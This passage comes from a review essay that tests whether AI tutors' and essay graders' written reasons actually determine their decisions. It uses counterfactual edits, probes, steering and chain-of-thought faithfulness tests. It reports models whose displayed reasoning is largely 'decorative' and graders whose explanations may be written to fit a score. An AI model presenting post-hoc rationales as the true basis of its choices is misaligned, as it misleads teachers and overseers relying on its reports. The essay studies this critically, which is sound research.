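Other developers make similar claims with less evidence. *SLOW* (2026) describes a tutor with a "Reasoning Workspace" that displays its diagnoses and the strategies it considered. The paper contrasts this with "post-hoc rationales" and says that the displayed steps shape the tutor's decisions. Its example is an exercise in ordering historical events, in which the tutor revises its estimate of the learner from "unknown" to "insufficiently known". A reader can follow the steps, but to know whether one of them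 shaped the decision, they would need to see what happened when that step was changed.

### Changing what the tutor knows

Borchers and Shou (2025) ran a more direct, counterfactual test in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, using 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a parent's help. They asked three language models to recommend what the parent should say. They then removed one item at a time from the prompt: the student's correct steps, the student's errors, the suggested next step, the hints shown so far, or the skills involved. This produced 1,350 responses.

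Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant. Llama3-70B's responses changed when the student's errors were removed (p = 0.035), but one such result in 15 comparisons could be due to chance. GPT-4o's responses did not change significantly with any of the removals.

Borchers and Shou's test was hard to pass. They compared each response with the response to the same moment with one item removed. They then tested whether the two differed more than randomly paired responses, most of which came from different moments and often concerned different equations. A model could have changed its advice sensibly when an error was removed and still have failed, because the equation stayed the same. The models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The study's method is useful, but its results are poor evidence that today's tutors ignore student data.

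Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, gave tutors a false diagnosis. They used five small models as tutors and GPT-5-mini as a simulated student with a specific misconception in maths. After five turns of tutoring, the student attempted a new problem that tested the same idea. Each version of the experiment had 530 conversations:

| What the tutor was told | Student solved the new problem |
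|---|---|
| The student's real misconception | 76.6% |
| A wrong misconception of the same broad type | 80.8% |
| No diagnosis | 78.5% |

The tutors did no better with the right diagnosis than with the wrong one. The small advantage for the wrong diagnosis could be chance (p = 0.078). If a tutor like this recorded "the student has misconception X" and then taught, on these results the outcome would probably have been similar with a different misconception, although a teacher would naturally assume that X had guided the teaching.

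Lee, Woo and colleagues list several possible explanations. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or they may have used it but the simulated student would have recovered with any reasonable help. The student did need help, since it solved only 6.6% of the problems without tutoring, but real students may be harder to correct. The experiment measured the student's success and not the tutor's moves, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

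When the tutors had the correct diagnosis and could choose freely among five teaching strategies, such as giving a counterexample or explaining the rule directly, they fell into what the paper calls a "strategy monoculture", favouring one strategy. A tutor might still use its diagnosis to adapt the wording to the student. But if it recorded that it chose the strategy because of this student's misconception, that reason would be doubtful, because it would probably have chosen the same strategy for most other students.

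The study provides limited evidence about better tutors. The wrong diagnosis was always of the same broad type as the right one, the prompts presented it in a single format, and the tutors had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested two stronger models in another part of the study but did not give them false diagnoses.

### Working backwards from the choices

Researchers can also ignore the tutor's stated reasons and look at many of its choices to find the method that best predicts them. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 language models, using a puzzle from earlier research on human teachers. Mentalizing means reasoning about what is in someone else's mind, in this case what a learner knows.

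The puzzle is a map of numbered circles, each worth some points. A learner travels from the top to the bottom and collects points on the way, but knows only some of the connections between circles. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. The teacher knows that the learner took the best route they could find.

In one example from the instructions, the learner goes from circle 0 to 1 to 5 to 8. Those circles are worth 0, 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of 4. Circle 7 is worth 3 points, and the map has a connection from 5 to 7. If the teacher reveals it, the learner can go 0, 1, 5, 7 and score 6.

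A teacher could arrive at that advice in at least two ways, and the advice alone can't show which one the teacher used. A teacher who reasons about the learner would conclude that the learner can't have known about the connection from 5 to 7, or they would have used it. A teacher following a simple reward rule would add up the points at the two ends of each connection and reveal the one with the highest total, which is also the connection from 5 to 7, with 1 + 3 = 4 points.

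A different route on the same map would distinguish the reward rule from reasoning about the learner. Suppose the learner goes 0, 2, 5, 7 and scores 5, because circle 2 is worth 1 point. The reward rule still picks the connection from 5 to 7, which the learner has just used. A teacher who reasons about the learner would notice that going through circle 1 would have scored 6. The learner must therefore be missing the connection from 0 to 1, the one from 1 to 5, or both, and the teacher should reveal one of those.

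Harootonian and colleagues turned each method into a mathematical model. Their "Bayes-Optimal Teacher" considers every set of connections, K, that the learner might know. It works out how likely each set is given the learner's route, and calculates the average gain from revealing a connection x:

**value of x = Σ P(K | route) × (best score knowing K and x − best score knowing K)**

Suppose the three possibilities in the second example are equally likely. Revealing the connection from 0 to 1 raises the score by one point if it is the only one missing and otherwise does nothing, so its value is 1/3. Revealing the connection from 5 to 7 has a value of 0.

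The rival models included weaker versions of this teacher. One uses the connections the learner's route required, but without the assumption that the route was the best the learner knew. Another doesn't use the route at all. Other rivals were simple rules based on points or on how far down the map a connection lies, and models that solve the map as a puzzle without representing a learner. The researchers fitted each model to the choices in every run and compared the fits with a score that penalises extra parameters.

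The Bayes-Optimal Teacher best explained most language models' choices overall. Human teachers had been more divided. Some reasoned about the learner, while others relied on simple rules. A few language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also showed a mixture.

This is better evidence about the basis of a decision than a matching explanation, because the rival methods predict different choices on many maps. But it doesn't settle how the models made their choices. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a complicated shortcut for turning routes and points into good advice without representing what the learner knows. They suggest testing the models on maps where shortcuts fail, or with learners who behave in unfamiliar ways.

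### Asking for reasoning about the learner

Harootonian and colleagues then asked some of the models to reason about the learner. Before giving advice on each of 15 training maps, these models had to name three connections that the learner probably didn't know. Others had to name three connections to the circles with the most points, and a control group went straight to the advice. All of them then advised, without the extra step, on five test maps where the simple reward rule gave bad advice.

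The models did the extra step well. Those asked about the learner tended to pick connections that the learner was unlikely to know. But their later advice didn't reliably improve, while human teachers' advice had improved after the same exercise. Several models gave worse advice after an extra step, especially the step about points. For some, the decline had already appeared during training, when they gave advice immediately after the step.

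One reason may be that most of the models already chose much as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher would, which left little room to improve, but that can't explain why some got worse. Harootonian and colleagues conclude that language models can complete such a step without using it to choose an action. Copa's agents may likewise write evidence without using it to make their choices.

The puzzle is much simpler than a classroom. Its learner always takes the best route they know, and researchers can calculate the best advice for each map. A real student who asks where to drop a package might be confused, impatient or checking an answer, and teachers could reasonably disagree about what to do next.

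### How rarely researchers test the connection

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 studies of conversational tutors and related tools, published through August 2026. Only 20 had an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge, misconceptions, goals or feelings, and 14 of those used it to choose or change a later teaching action. Nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured some result for the learner or the task.

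These figures count studies that built the connection, so they don't show how many tested it. Adak and colleagues stress that supplying a learner model to a tutor shows only that the information was available. They want researchers to show that it mattered by removing it, changing it in a controlled way, or finding evidence from real users that it alters the teaching and helps performance. They don't count how many of the 14 studies did so, but they list testing this connection among the field's open problems.

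Adak and colleagues list Borchers and Shou's study among the nine with every component, yet that study found little sign that the models responded to student information. They list Copa among the 14 studies that use a learner model to choose an action, and they classify its evidence as evidence about teaching quality, one level below evidence about what students go on to do.

Researchers could test Copa's connection with the data they already have. They could rerun the 238 turns with the same student messages but another pair's learner model, and count how often the policy changed. They would also need to rerun the original turns several times, because a language model can choose differently on the same input.

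## Do AI graders score by the criteria they cite?

Graders are easier to test than tutors because a rubric states in advance what should earn marks. A person can score the same answer for comparison, and a researcher can change the answer and see whether the score changes. A teacher can check whether an answer meets the criterion an AI grader cites, but it is harder to find out whether the grader based the score on that criterion.

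### From a quotation to a score

The Vanderbilt University group that built Copa has also developed graders that quote the student, refer to the rubric and then give a score. The group tested them in a middle-school course in which students redesign a schoolyard to reduce water runoff. In one question, a fictional student, Morgan, tests two designs, and the students say whether the tests show which is better. The tests don't, because Morgan used a different amount of rainfall for each design. Students get 3 points if they notice the difference in rainfall and 4 if they also explain that it makes the comparison unfair.

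One student answered no, because "Morgan has different inches of rainfall" and so the test was "not equal or fair". The researchers put this answer in the grader's prompt as a worked example, followed by reasoning that goes roughly like this:

- The student answers "no", which is correct.
- "Different inches of rainfall" shows that the student noticed the difference between the tests.
- "Not equal or fair" shows that the student understands why the difference matters.
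- The answer meets the criteria for 4 points, so the score is 4.

The grader follows the same pattern for new answers. The quotations and reasoning are a chain of thought because the model writes them before the score.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this method with GPT-4. Two researchers scored a fifth of the answers separately, discussed their disagreements, and turned some of the answers into worked examples. They then ran the grader on more answers and read its reasoning wherever its score was wrong. On one item, about a diagram of rainfall and runoff, more than half of the undeserved points came from one mistake. GPT-4 gave the point to students who wrote that the arrows should change direction, when only the runoff arrow should. In a step they call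 active learning, the researchers added one of these answers to the prompt with corrected reasoning.

Such a repair might work even if the written reasoning doesn't determine the score, because the new example also contains the correct score, which could change the model's scoring on its own.

The 2024 results for the simplest question fit that possibility. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

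**QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), where w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²**

Here *i* and *j* are the two scores an answer received, and *k* is the number of possible scores. *O* is the number of answers that received that pair of scores, and *E* is the number expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/16 and a two-point disagreement has a weight of 4/16.

With only the rubric, GPT-4 had a QWK of 0.68. Adding four scored examples without reasoning raised it to 1.00, while adding four with reasoning raised it to 0.89, which active learning increased to 0.95. The test used at most 54 answers, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.89 came from about two of them. The reasoning may not have made scoring worse, but GPT-4 scored this question well without it.

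### What the agreement figures can establish

Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025), in *CoTAL*, extended the method to three longer tasks with 175 students aged 11 and 12. Teachers and researchers first write the questions and rubrics together. The researchers then build and revise the prompt, and finally teachers and students criticise the results. The comparison was with GPT-4 giving scores only, without worked examples:

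| Task | QWK, scores only | QWK, CoTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules for rainfall and runoff (average of nine criteria) | 0.826 | 0.916 |
| Finding bugs in a program (average of five criteria) | 0.567 | 0.706 |
| Judging Morgan's two tests | 0.970 | 0.965 |

Wrong scores for Morgan's tests fell from four to two out of 32, but the QWK went down slightly because one of the two was off by more than a point. Across the three tasks, CoTAL's scores matched the researchers' in 94.7% of 550 scoring decisions.

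CoTAL added worked examples and reasoning together, so these figures can't show how much the reasoning contributed. A later grader gives a better comparison. In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues describe Inquizzitor, which scored similar tasks for 104 students and then discussed the scores with them. It used GPT-4o, and its prompt told the model to quote the answer, match the quotation to the rubric and then score. The researchers built up the prompt in stages and tested each on 50 answers per task:

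| Prompt | Rules (QWK) | Bugs (QWK) | Morgan's tests (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubric | 0.913 | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| Two scored examples added | 0.936 | 0.945 | 0.807 |
| Explanations added to the examples | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.849 |
| Active learning added | Not used | Not used | 0.906 |

Adding explanations raised agreement on every task, but only by 0.02 to 0.04, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. For Morgan's tests, the prompt with explained examples still did worse than the prompt with no examples. Even a large improvement in agreement would not show whether a particular score came from the criteria cited with it, because a grader can reach the same score as a human for different reasons.

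### When the reasons point to a different score

In some of CoTAL's errors, GPT-4 gave reasons and then a score that didn't follow from them. One student wrote that if rainfall equals the absorption limit (the most water the ground can absorb), absorption should be set to the absorption limit. The rubric accepts either "rainfall" or "absorption limit" here. GPT-4 quoted the student and correctly reported that the rubric accepts either, but called the answer incorrect and withheld the point.

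In another case, GPT-4 added a criterion of its own. A student said that Morgan's designs couldn't be compared because one was better on cost and the other on absorption. Human scorers gave this answer 2 points for discussing the design constraints. GPT-4 wrote that the answer showed an understanding of the trade-offs, but didn't give it 2 points because the student hadn't mentioned the constraints "by name", which neither the rubric nor the prompt required. The explanation was useful here because a teacher could compare it with the rubric and overturn the score.

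Arithmetic errors caused a third kind of mismatch. On the task with nine criteria, the version of GPT-4 that gave only scores reported a total one point below the sum of its own marks for 7 of 32 students. With CoTAL, this happened for two students. A language model generates the total as text, just as it generates the marks, so the total may not equal their sum. A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software add the marks.

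Teachers can catch these mistakes because the reasons and the score visibly disagree. No disagreement would be visible if a grader settled on a score for some other reason and then wrote an explanation to fit. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that CoTAL's explanations come from the text GPT-4 generates, and are meant to match the grading criteria, not to interpret the model's internal logic.

Two teachers interviewed about CoTAL, each with more than 20 years' experience, thought it scored accurately. One took an assessment, got 6 out of 9, and said the explanation had identified her misunderstanding. The other thought an AI grader might be fairer, because teachers tend to fill in gaps for students they know, thinking, "I know, they meant that, even though they didn't say it". Both wanted the grader to point out students who needed a teacher's help and suggest what to do next. In a class of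 23 students, 61% found the explanations helpful. These comments are about whether the explanations fitted the answers, which a teacher can see.

Inquizzitor stores each score with the chain of thought behind it and draws on both when a student asks about the score. Teachers had asked that it keep its scores consistent and resist pressure to change them. Students did pressure it, but it yielded in only about 1% of its messages on one task and a smaller share on the others. One student called it "very accurate but also a bit stubborn". Its replies to students are rationales for the score, even though the stored reasoning came before the score. It can't check a student's claim that a score is wrong, so it defends wrong scores along with right ones. Cohn and colleagues plan to add such a check.

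The Inquizzitor study also reports "faithfulness", but uses the word for how well the messages follow intended teaching principles. For example, another language model judged that 51% to 57% of the messages, depending on the task, failed to help students set goals. This measures teaching quality, not how Inquizzitor chose its scores.

### Reasons that resemble a human rater's

If an AI grader and a human rater give similar reasons, the AI's reasons may seem more trustworthy. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the two for 30 emails written by American college students learning Chinese. Seven language models scored each email from 0 to 6 and justified the score. The researchers then measured how similar each justification was to a certified rater's, using the cosine similarity of embeddings, as Copa's developers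 did. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models Hua and colleagues tested, the model's reasons were on average slightly more similar to the rater's when their scores differed by a point than when they matched, though for one of the six this is based on a single email. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasons were consistently more similar when the scores matched. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but its reasons were less similar to the rater's than o1's were.

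So a model can write much the same reasons as a human but give a different score, or give the same score with different reasons. The measure is also crude because the researchers removed all non-English characters before comparing the texts. This would have deleted any Chinese that a justification quoted from the student's email, so they may have compared only the general remarks around the evidence.

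### Can the reasons alone predict the score?

Another approach is to test whether an essay's score can be predicted from the reasons alone. In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B write a separate comment on each rubric quality of a school essay, such as content or organisation. They then trained five smaller models to predict human raters' scores. One version of each model saw only the essay and another saw only the comments.

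Most models that saw only the comments reached over 80% of the QWK of their essay-only versions on nearly every quality. The exception was Pegasus, a model designed for summarising text, which reached about 40% with GPT's comments and 50% with Llama's. Chu and colleagues describe this comparison as a test of faithfulness, following earlier studies that used it as a stand-in for faithfulness, and say the comments partly explain the models' predictions.

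The test shows that the comments contain a lot of information about the quality of the essays, but it can't show that they caused the scores. The comments predicted the human raters' scores even though the raters had scored the essays years earlier and never saw the comments. The essay-only models never saw the comments either.

A grader with a hidden rule could pass, like the invented tutor that looked only at task mastery. If it scored essays by length alone but wrote "the ideas are well developed" on long ones and "the ideas need more detail" on short ones, its comments would predict its scores perfectly.

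Chu and colleagues also trained models on the essays and comments together. For T5, the best of the five models, GPT's comments raised the average QWK from 0.695 to 0.708. When the researchers retrained the models without the comment on one quality, the scores for that quality usually became less accurate. The comments can affect the score because they are part of the scorer's input. But the scorer also reads the essay, so a teacher who sees the comments can't tell how much of the score came from each.

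### Changing the essay

Counterfactual tests give more direct evidence of what a grader responds to. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, altered essays by English learners in eight ways that should affect the score under common rubrics. They corrected all the errors, or added errors in spelling, verb agreement or word order. They also took corrected essays and made the vocabulary and sentences more complex or simpler. Finally, they shuffled the sentences within paragraphs or across the whole essay.

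The study compared language models such as GPT-4 with BERT and similar models, which are older, smaller and trained on thousands of scored essays. The score changes in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5 and come from essays written for the TOEFL, an English test. The last column comes from a smaller test of GPT-4's written feedback on school students' essays.

| Change to the essay | Change in BERT's score | Change in GPT-4's score | Pairs in which GPT-4's feedback revealed the change |
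|---|---|---|---|
| All errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.92 | 72% |
| Spelling errors added | −0.92 | −0.80 | 68% |
| Verb agreement errors added | −0.22 | −0.35 | 48% |
| Words put in the wrong order | −1.26 | −0.80 | 80% |
| Language made more complex | +0.42 | +0.66 | 100% |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | −0.24 | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.24 | 40% |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.29 | 20% |

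BERT agreed much better with human raters on these essays than GPT-4 did, with a QWK of 0.74 compared with 0.38, but it gave almost the same score when the sentences were in random order. GPT-4's scores moved in the expected direction after every change to the essays. If a program had added the comment "clear and logical organisation" to BERT's high scores, they would have looked well justified, even though organisation had almost no effect on them.

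Llama 3 70B scored TOEFL essays an average of 1.19 points higher after they were rewritten in more complex language. One student wrote about opening "my own personal store", which the rewrite turned into plans to "inaugurate my own boutique". Rubrics do reward a wide vocabulary, but many teachers would call the new version overwritten.

GPT-4 scored each essay first and wrote its feedback in a later step. Three trained annotators compared the feedback on the original and altered versions without seeing the essays, and voted on whether it revealed the change. There were 200 pairs, about 25 for each type of change. The feedback always revealed when the language had been made more complex, but it revealed shuffling across the whole essay only about one time in five.

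Wang and colleagues suggest that the original essays were already poorly organised, so GPT-4 criticised the organisation of both the original and shuffled versions. That would make the feedback reasonable but uninformative, since shuffling an essay would barely change the advice. When a change to an essay did affect the feedback, it also affected the score, but the feedback was still a rationale.

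These tests have limits. Misspelling 30% of the words in half the sentences also makes an essay harder to follow, so a lower score may not reflect spelling alone. The researchers didn't alter the content or its relevance to the question, because that would have changed the language too. The tests also used models that are now old.

In a newer test, the model makes the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit a text to try to reverse their own decision about it. If the decision changes, the model has found something the decision depends on. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but less likely to change the decision. The study didn't cover graders, but it raises the possibility that a prompt requiring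 rubric-based reasons makes a grader's explanations more convincing but less faithful.

### Deleting the evidence

When a grader names the sentences behind its score, researchers can test that explanation by deleting those sentences and scoring the text again. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this with transcripts of maths lessons in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They tested language models on 1,230 segments of 15 minutes each. Expert observers had rated the teachers' feedback to students in each segment from 1 to 7.

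The models scored each segment and, when prompted separately, listed the ten sentences that mattered most. Bueno and colleagues call these lists rationales, though the lists contain no written reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained smaller BERT-type models to predict the ratings and used SHAP, a mathematical method, to choose the sentences.

SHAP estimates a sentence's contribution by averaging how much the score changes when the sentence is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose a transcript scores 3 without sentences A and B, 4 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 5 with both. Adding A raises the score by 1 if B is absent and by 2 if B is present, so A's contribution is 1.5. Adding B raises it by 0 or 1, so B's contribution is 0.5. Together they account for the full rise of 2 points.

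The researchers deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and averaged the resulting changes in score. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so this average is the total change divided by ten. The table shows the total, alongside the result of deleting random sentences of similar length.

| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Fall in score, chosen sentences | Fall in score, random sentences |
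|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' own choices, but these totals are more mixed. The sentences Qwen3 235B chose affected its score more than SHAP's choices affected the scores of any of the smaller models, while Mistral Small's choices had hardly more effect than random ones. The totals also hide some effects, because a sentence that raises the score when deleted can cancel out one that lowers it.

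The case for SHAP is stronger when the researchers test each list on the other kind of model. Deleting the top sentence that SHAP found for a smaller model often changed a language model's score sharply, while deleting the sentences that language models chose had little effect on the smaller models. But a list could still describe its own model's behaviour correctly even if it doesn't predict another model's.

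On average, only one or two of the ten sentences a language model listed as evidence were also on SHAP's list. A teacher who asked why a lesson got a 4 would therefore get almost completely different answers from the two methods. Both answers might look sensible, since both methods mostly chose things the teacher had said.

None of the scorers was accurate enough to rely on. Giving every segment the same middling score produces an average error of 0.96 points. The best of the smaller models only matched that, and the best language model did worse, at 1.02. Deleting sentences also leaves gaps in a conversation, and the gaps themselves might affect the score. The study is therefore more useful for showing how to test cited evidence than for evaluating today's graders.

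### Does a model keep the criteria apart?

A rubric with separate marks for grammar and vocabulary relies on the grader being able to judge one without the other. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for this separation in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of 25 language models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or chat.

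The models scored 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The responses were short answers, opinion emails and full essays. Human raters had given each an overall score, guided by six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Not every criterion applied to every type of response.

Huang and colleagues first used probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a model's activations. For each layer of each model, they trained a regression to predict the human score from the activations just before the model wrote its own score. They held out each response in turn, trained on the rest and predicted its score.

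At the best layer, the probe explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores for essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. To check that this wasn't luck, the results were compared with those from shuffled scores. The probe did significantly better with the real scores in all 25 models for essays and in 22 for emails, but in only 9 for short answers. The models contained information about the quality of the longer responses. They may not have used it, and it usually faded towards the final layer, just before the model produced its score.

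The researchers then tested each criterion separately. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite 26 high-scoring responses to damage one criterion at a time. For example, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give" to damage grammar, and to "Three tuors will be given" to damage spelling. Two trained raters compared all 104 damaged versions with the originals and correctly identified the damaged criterion every time.

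Comparing the activations for the two versions gives a direction for each criterion:

**grammar direction = average activations for the originals − average activations for the versions with bad grammar**

If two criteria have the same direction, the model doesn't distinguish them in this way. In the emails and essays, the directions were partly separate. The directions for grammar and relevance of the argument were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.10 after a correction for noise, while those for grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49. In the short answers, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable.

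In the last step, Huang and colleagues used steering: they added a direction to the model's activations while it graded and measured the change in the score. They calculated the score as an average weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4 gives an expected score of 3.4. For the damaged responses, they tried both the matching direction, such as grammar for bad grammar, and mismatched ones, such as vocabulary for bad grammar. If the criteria act as separate controls in the model, the matching direction should work better.

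Steering with the direction that matched the damage raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than steering with a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the effect of steering. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.0036 to 0.0117 points, so the advantage is probably real but far below the 0.05 points that the researchers had set as large enough to matter. For example, if steering with the grammar direction raised a score by 0.40 points, steering with vocabulary would typically raise it by about 0.39. Five of the six directions raised the score when they matched the damage, by averages of 0.17 to 0.36 points. The sixth, relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect.

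Overlap or noise in the directions could hide a real separation. Among the most reliably measured quarter of the directions, the matching direction's advantage rose to 8.3% of the effect, which is still small. When the researchers removed the overlap between each pair of directions, what remained of each still raised the score, but the matching one had no clear advantage. The problem was not limited to poor scorers, since the advantage was 1.9% in the seven models that agreed best with the human raters.

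Huang and colleagues compare the result to one shared control with five working handles. They suggest that the models may merge criteria that the test keeps separate, or may have picked up the halo effect, a habit of human raters in which a good overall impression raises the marks for every criterion. The responses had no human marks for the separate criteria, so Huang and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

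The result is also hard to interpret because the models gave only one overall score. Suppose a grader judged grammar and vocabulary independently and averaged the two marks. Raising either mark by a point would raise the average by half a point, whichever skill the student was weak in. This grader would also show no matching advantage, unless the mark for the undamaged skill was already at the top of its scale. The damaged responses came from high-scoring originals, so their other criteria were probably near the top, which makes the result more informative than it would otherwise be. Steering the marks for each criterion separately would be a clearer test.

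The findings may not apply to the graders that schools use, which are mostly larger models with further training. The models in this study agreed only modestly with human raters, with a median correlation of 0.41. The 75 responses came from a single test, and each direction depended on 5 to 12 pairs of texts. The models also gave scores without writing anything first, so the study didn't test written rationales. A grader like Inquizzitor, which has to quote the student's grammar mistakes before it gives a mark, might distinguish the criteria better, or it might write a separate paragraph for each one and still score them all by the same general impression.

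## Does written reasoning determine the answer that follows it?

When an AI grader writes "no common denominator" and then gives one mark out of three, the sentence may have influenced the mark. A researcher can check by changing the sentence to "correct common denominator", leaving the student's work unchanged, and having the model mark it again. If the mark stays the same, the sentence probably had little effect on it. This method works only on text that a researcher can edit, so it can't test hidden reasoning.

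### Editing the reasoning

Researchers still use the tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one of their problems, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what percentage of people own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2% from a list of answers. Lanham and colleagues edited reasoning like this in three main ways:

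- They cut it short after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20% in this problem, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't on the list, and chose 4.67%.
- They had a language model paraphrase the opening sentences, and then let the original model continue.

Each result has more than one possible explanation:

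| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The model needed the missing text, or the unfinished format confused it | The model could answer without the rest, although it may still have used it |
| Insert a mistake | The model used the text | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase changed the meaning | The meaning was enough, or the model ignored the text |

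Even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, it may also depend on something the reasoning leaves out. The tests can therefore show that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it fully explains the answer.

The effect of editing the reasoning varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues measured it with a score that is roughly the average chance that an edit changes the answer. For algebra word problems, the score was 0.44 when they cut the reasoning short and 0.52 when they inserted a mistake. For easy school science questions, it was only 0.02 and 0.07. Paraphrasing the reasoning had little effect on accuracy in almost every task, so the model probably wasn't relying on information hidden in its wording. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning came from its content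 and not just from the extra computation.

### Newer models

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 newer models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. The table shows how often a deletion changed the answer for five of these models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models.

| Model | Is this review positive or negative? | School maths |
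|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call most of this reasoning "decorative". They attribute the high figures for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, although companies don't disclose enough about their training to confirm this.

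A low figure can also come from repetition in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a review that read "very, very slow", and any one of them was enough for it to answer "negative". Deleting one still left four others and the review itself to support that answer.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* separate lines of reasoning that each reach the answer, deleting a sentence should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. Deleting a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, which is implausible. But their formula gives a maximum of 1,000, not a minimum. Two lines would be enough, because deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Comparing accuracy with and without the written reasoning gives better evidence that it had no effect. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged reviews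 no more accurately when they reasoned first.

The highest figures are also doubtful. When o4-mini was given only one sentence of its reasoning about a review, it repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Guessing at random between "positive" and "negative" would have matched that answer about half the time. Most likely, o4-mini often failed to give a usable answer after the edit, and the test counted each failure as a changed answer.

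Format can affect the results in the same way. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a prompt that made a model work through five steps before answering from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 32.6% when the researchers cut the reasoning after the second step. That is lower than the 44.7% that models averaged with no documents, so the cut probably did more than remove information. The researchers suggest it left the model partway through a form it couldn't finish. They put more trust in a test that inserted a mistake but left the form complete, which lowered accuracy to 28.0%. Truncating the reasoning of tutors that fill in named fields could cause the same problem.

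### Do the tests agree?

If these tests measured a single property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, checked this with three small models and four tests: truncation, mistakes, paraphrasing and filler text. Training a model for one test improved its results on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about 36 cases in each set would improve by chance.

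Sun and colleagues also used a test that makes the model forget the knowledge behind one step, without editing the text, and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test improved the text-editing results more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases.

Researchers disagree on how to score a model's answer after its reasoning is paraphrased. Sun and colleagues count an unchanged answer in the model's favour, whereas *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a changed one, because its paraphrases altered the reasoning so much that the paper treats them as damage.

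Expert judgement can't settle these disagreements. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, and agreed closely. They labelled as unfaithful 23% of the chains with correct answers and 52% of those with wrong answers. But they judged from signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions, which can't show whether the model used the reasoning. A claim that a tutor's reasoning "is faithful" therefore means little unless readers know which test was used.

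### A tutor with the answer key

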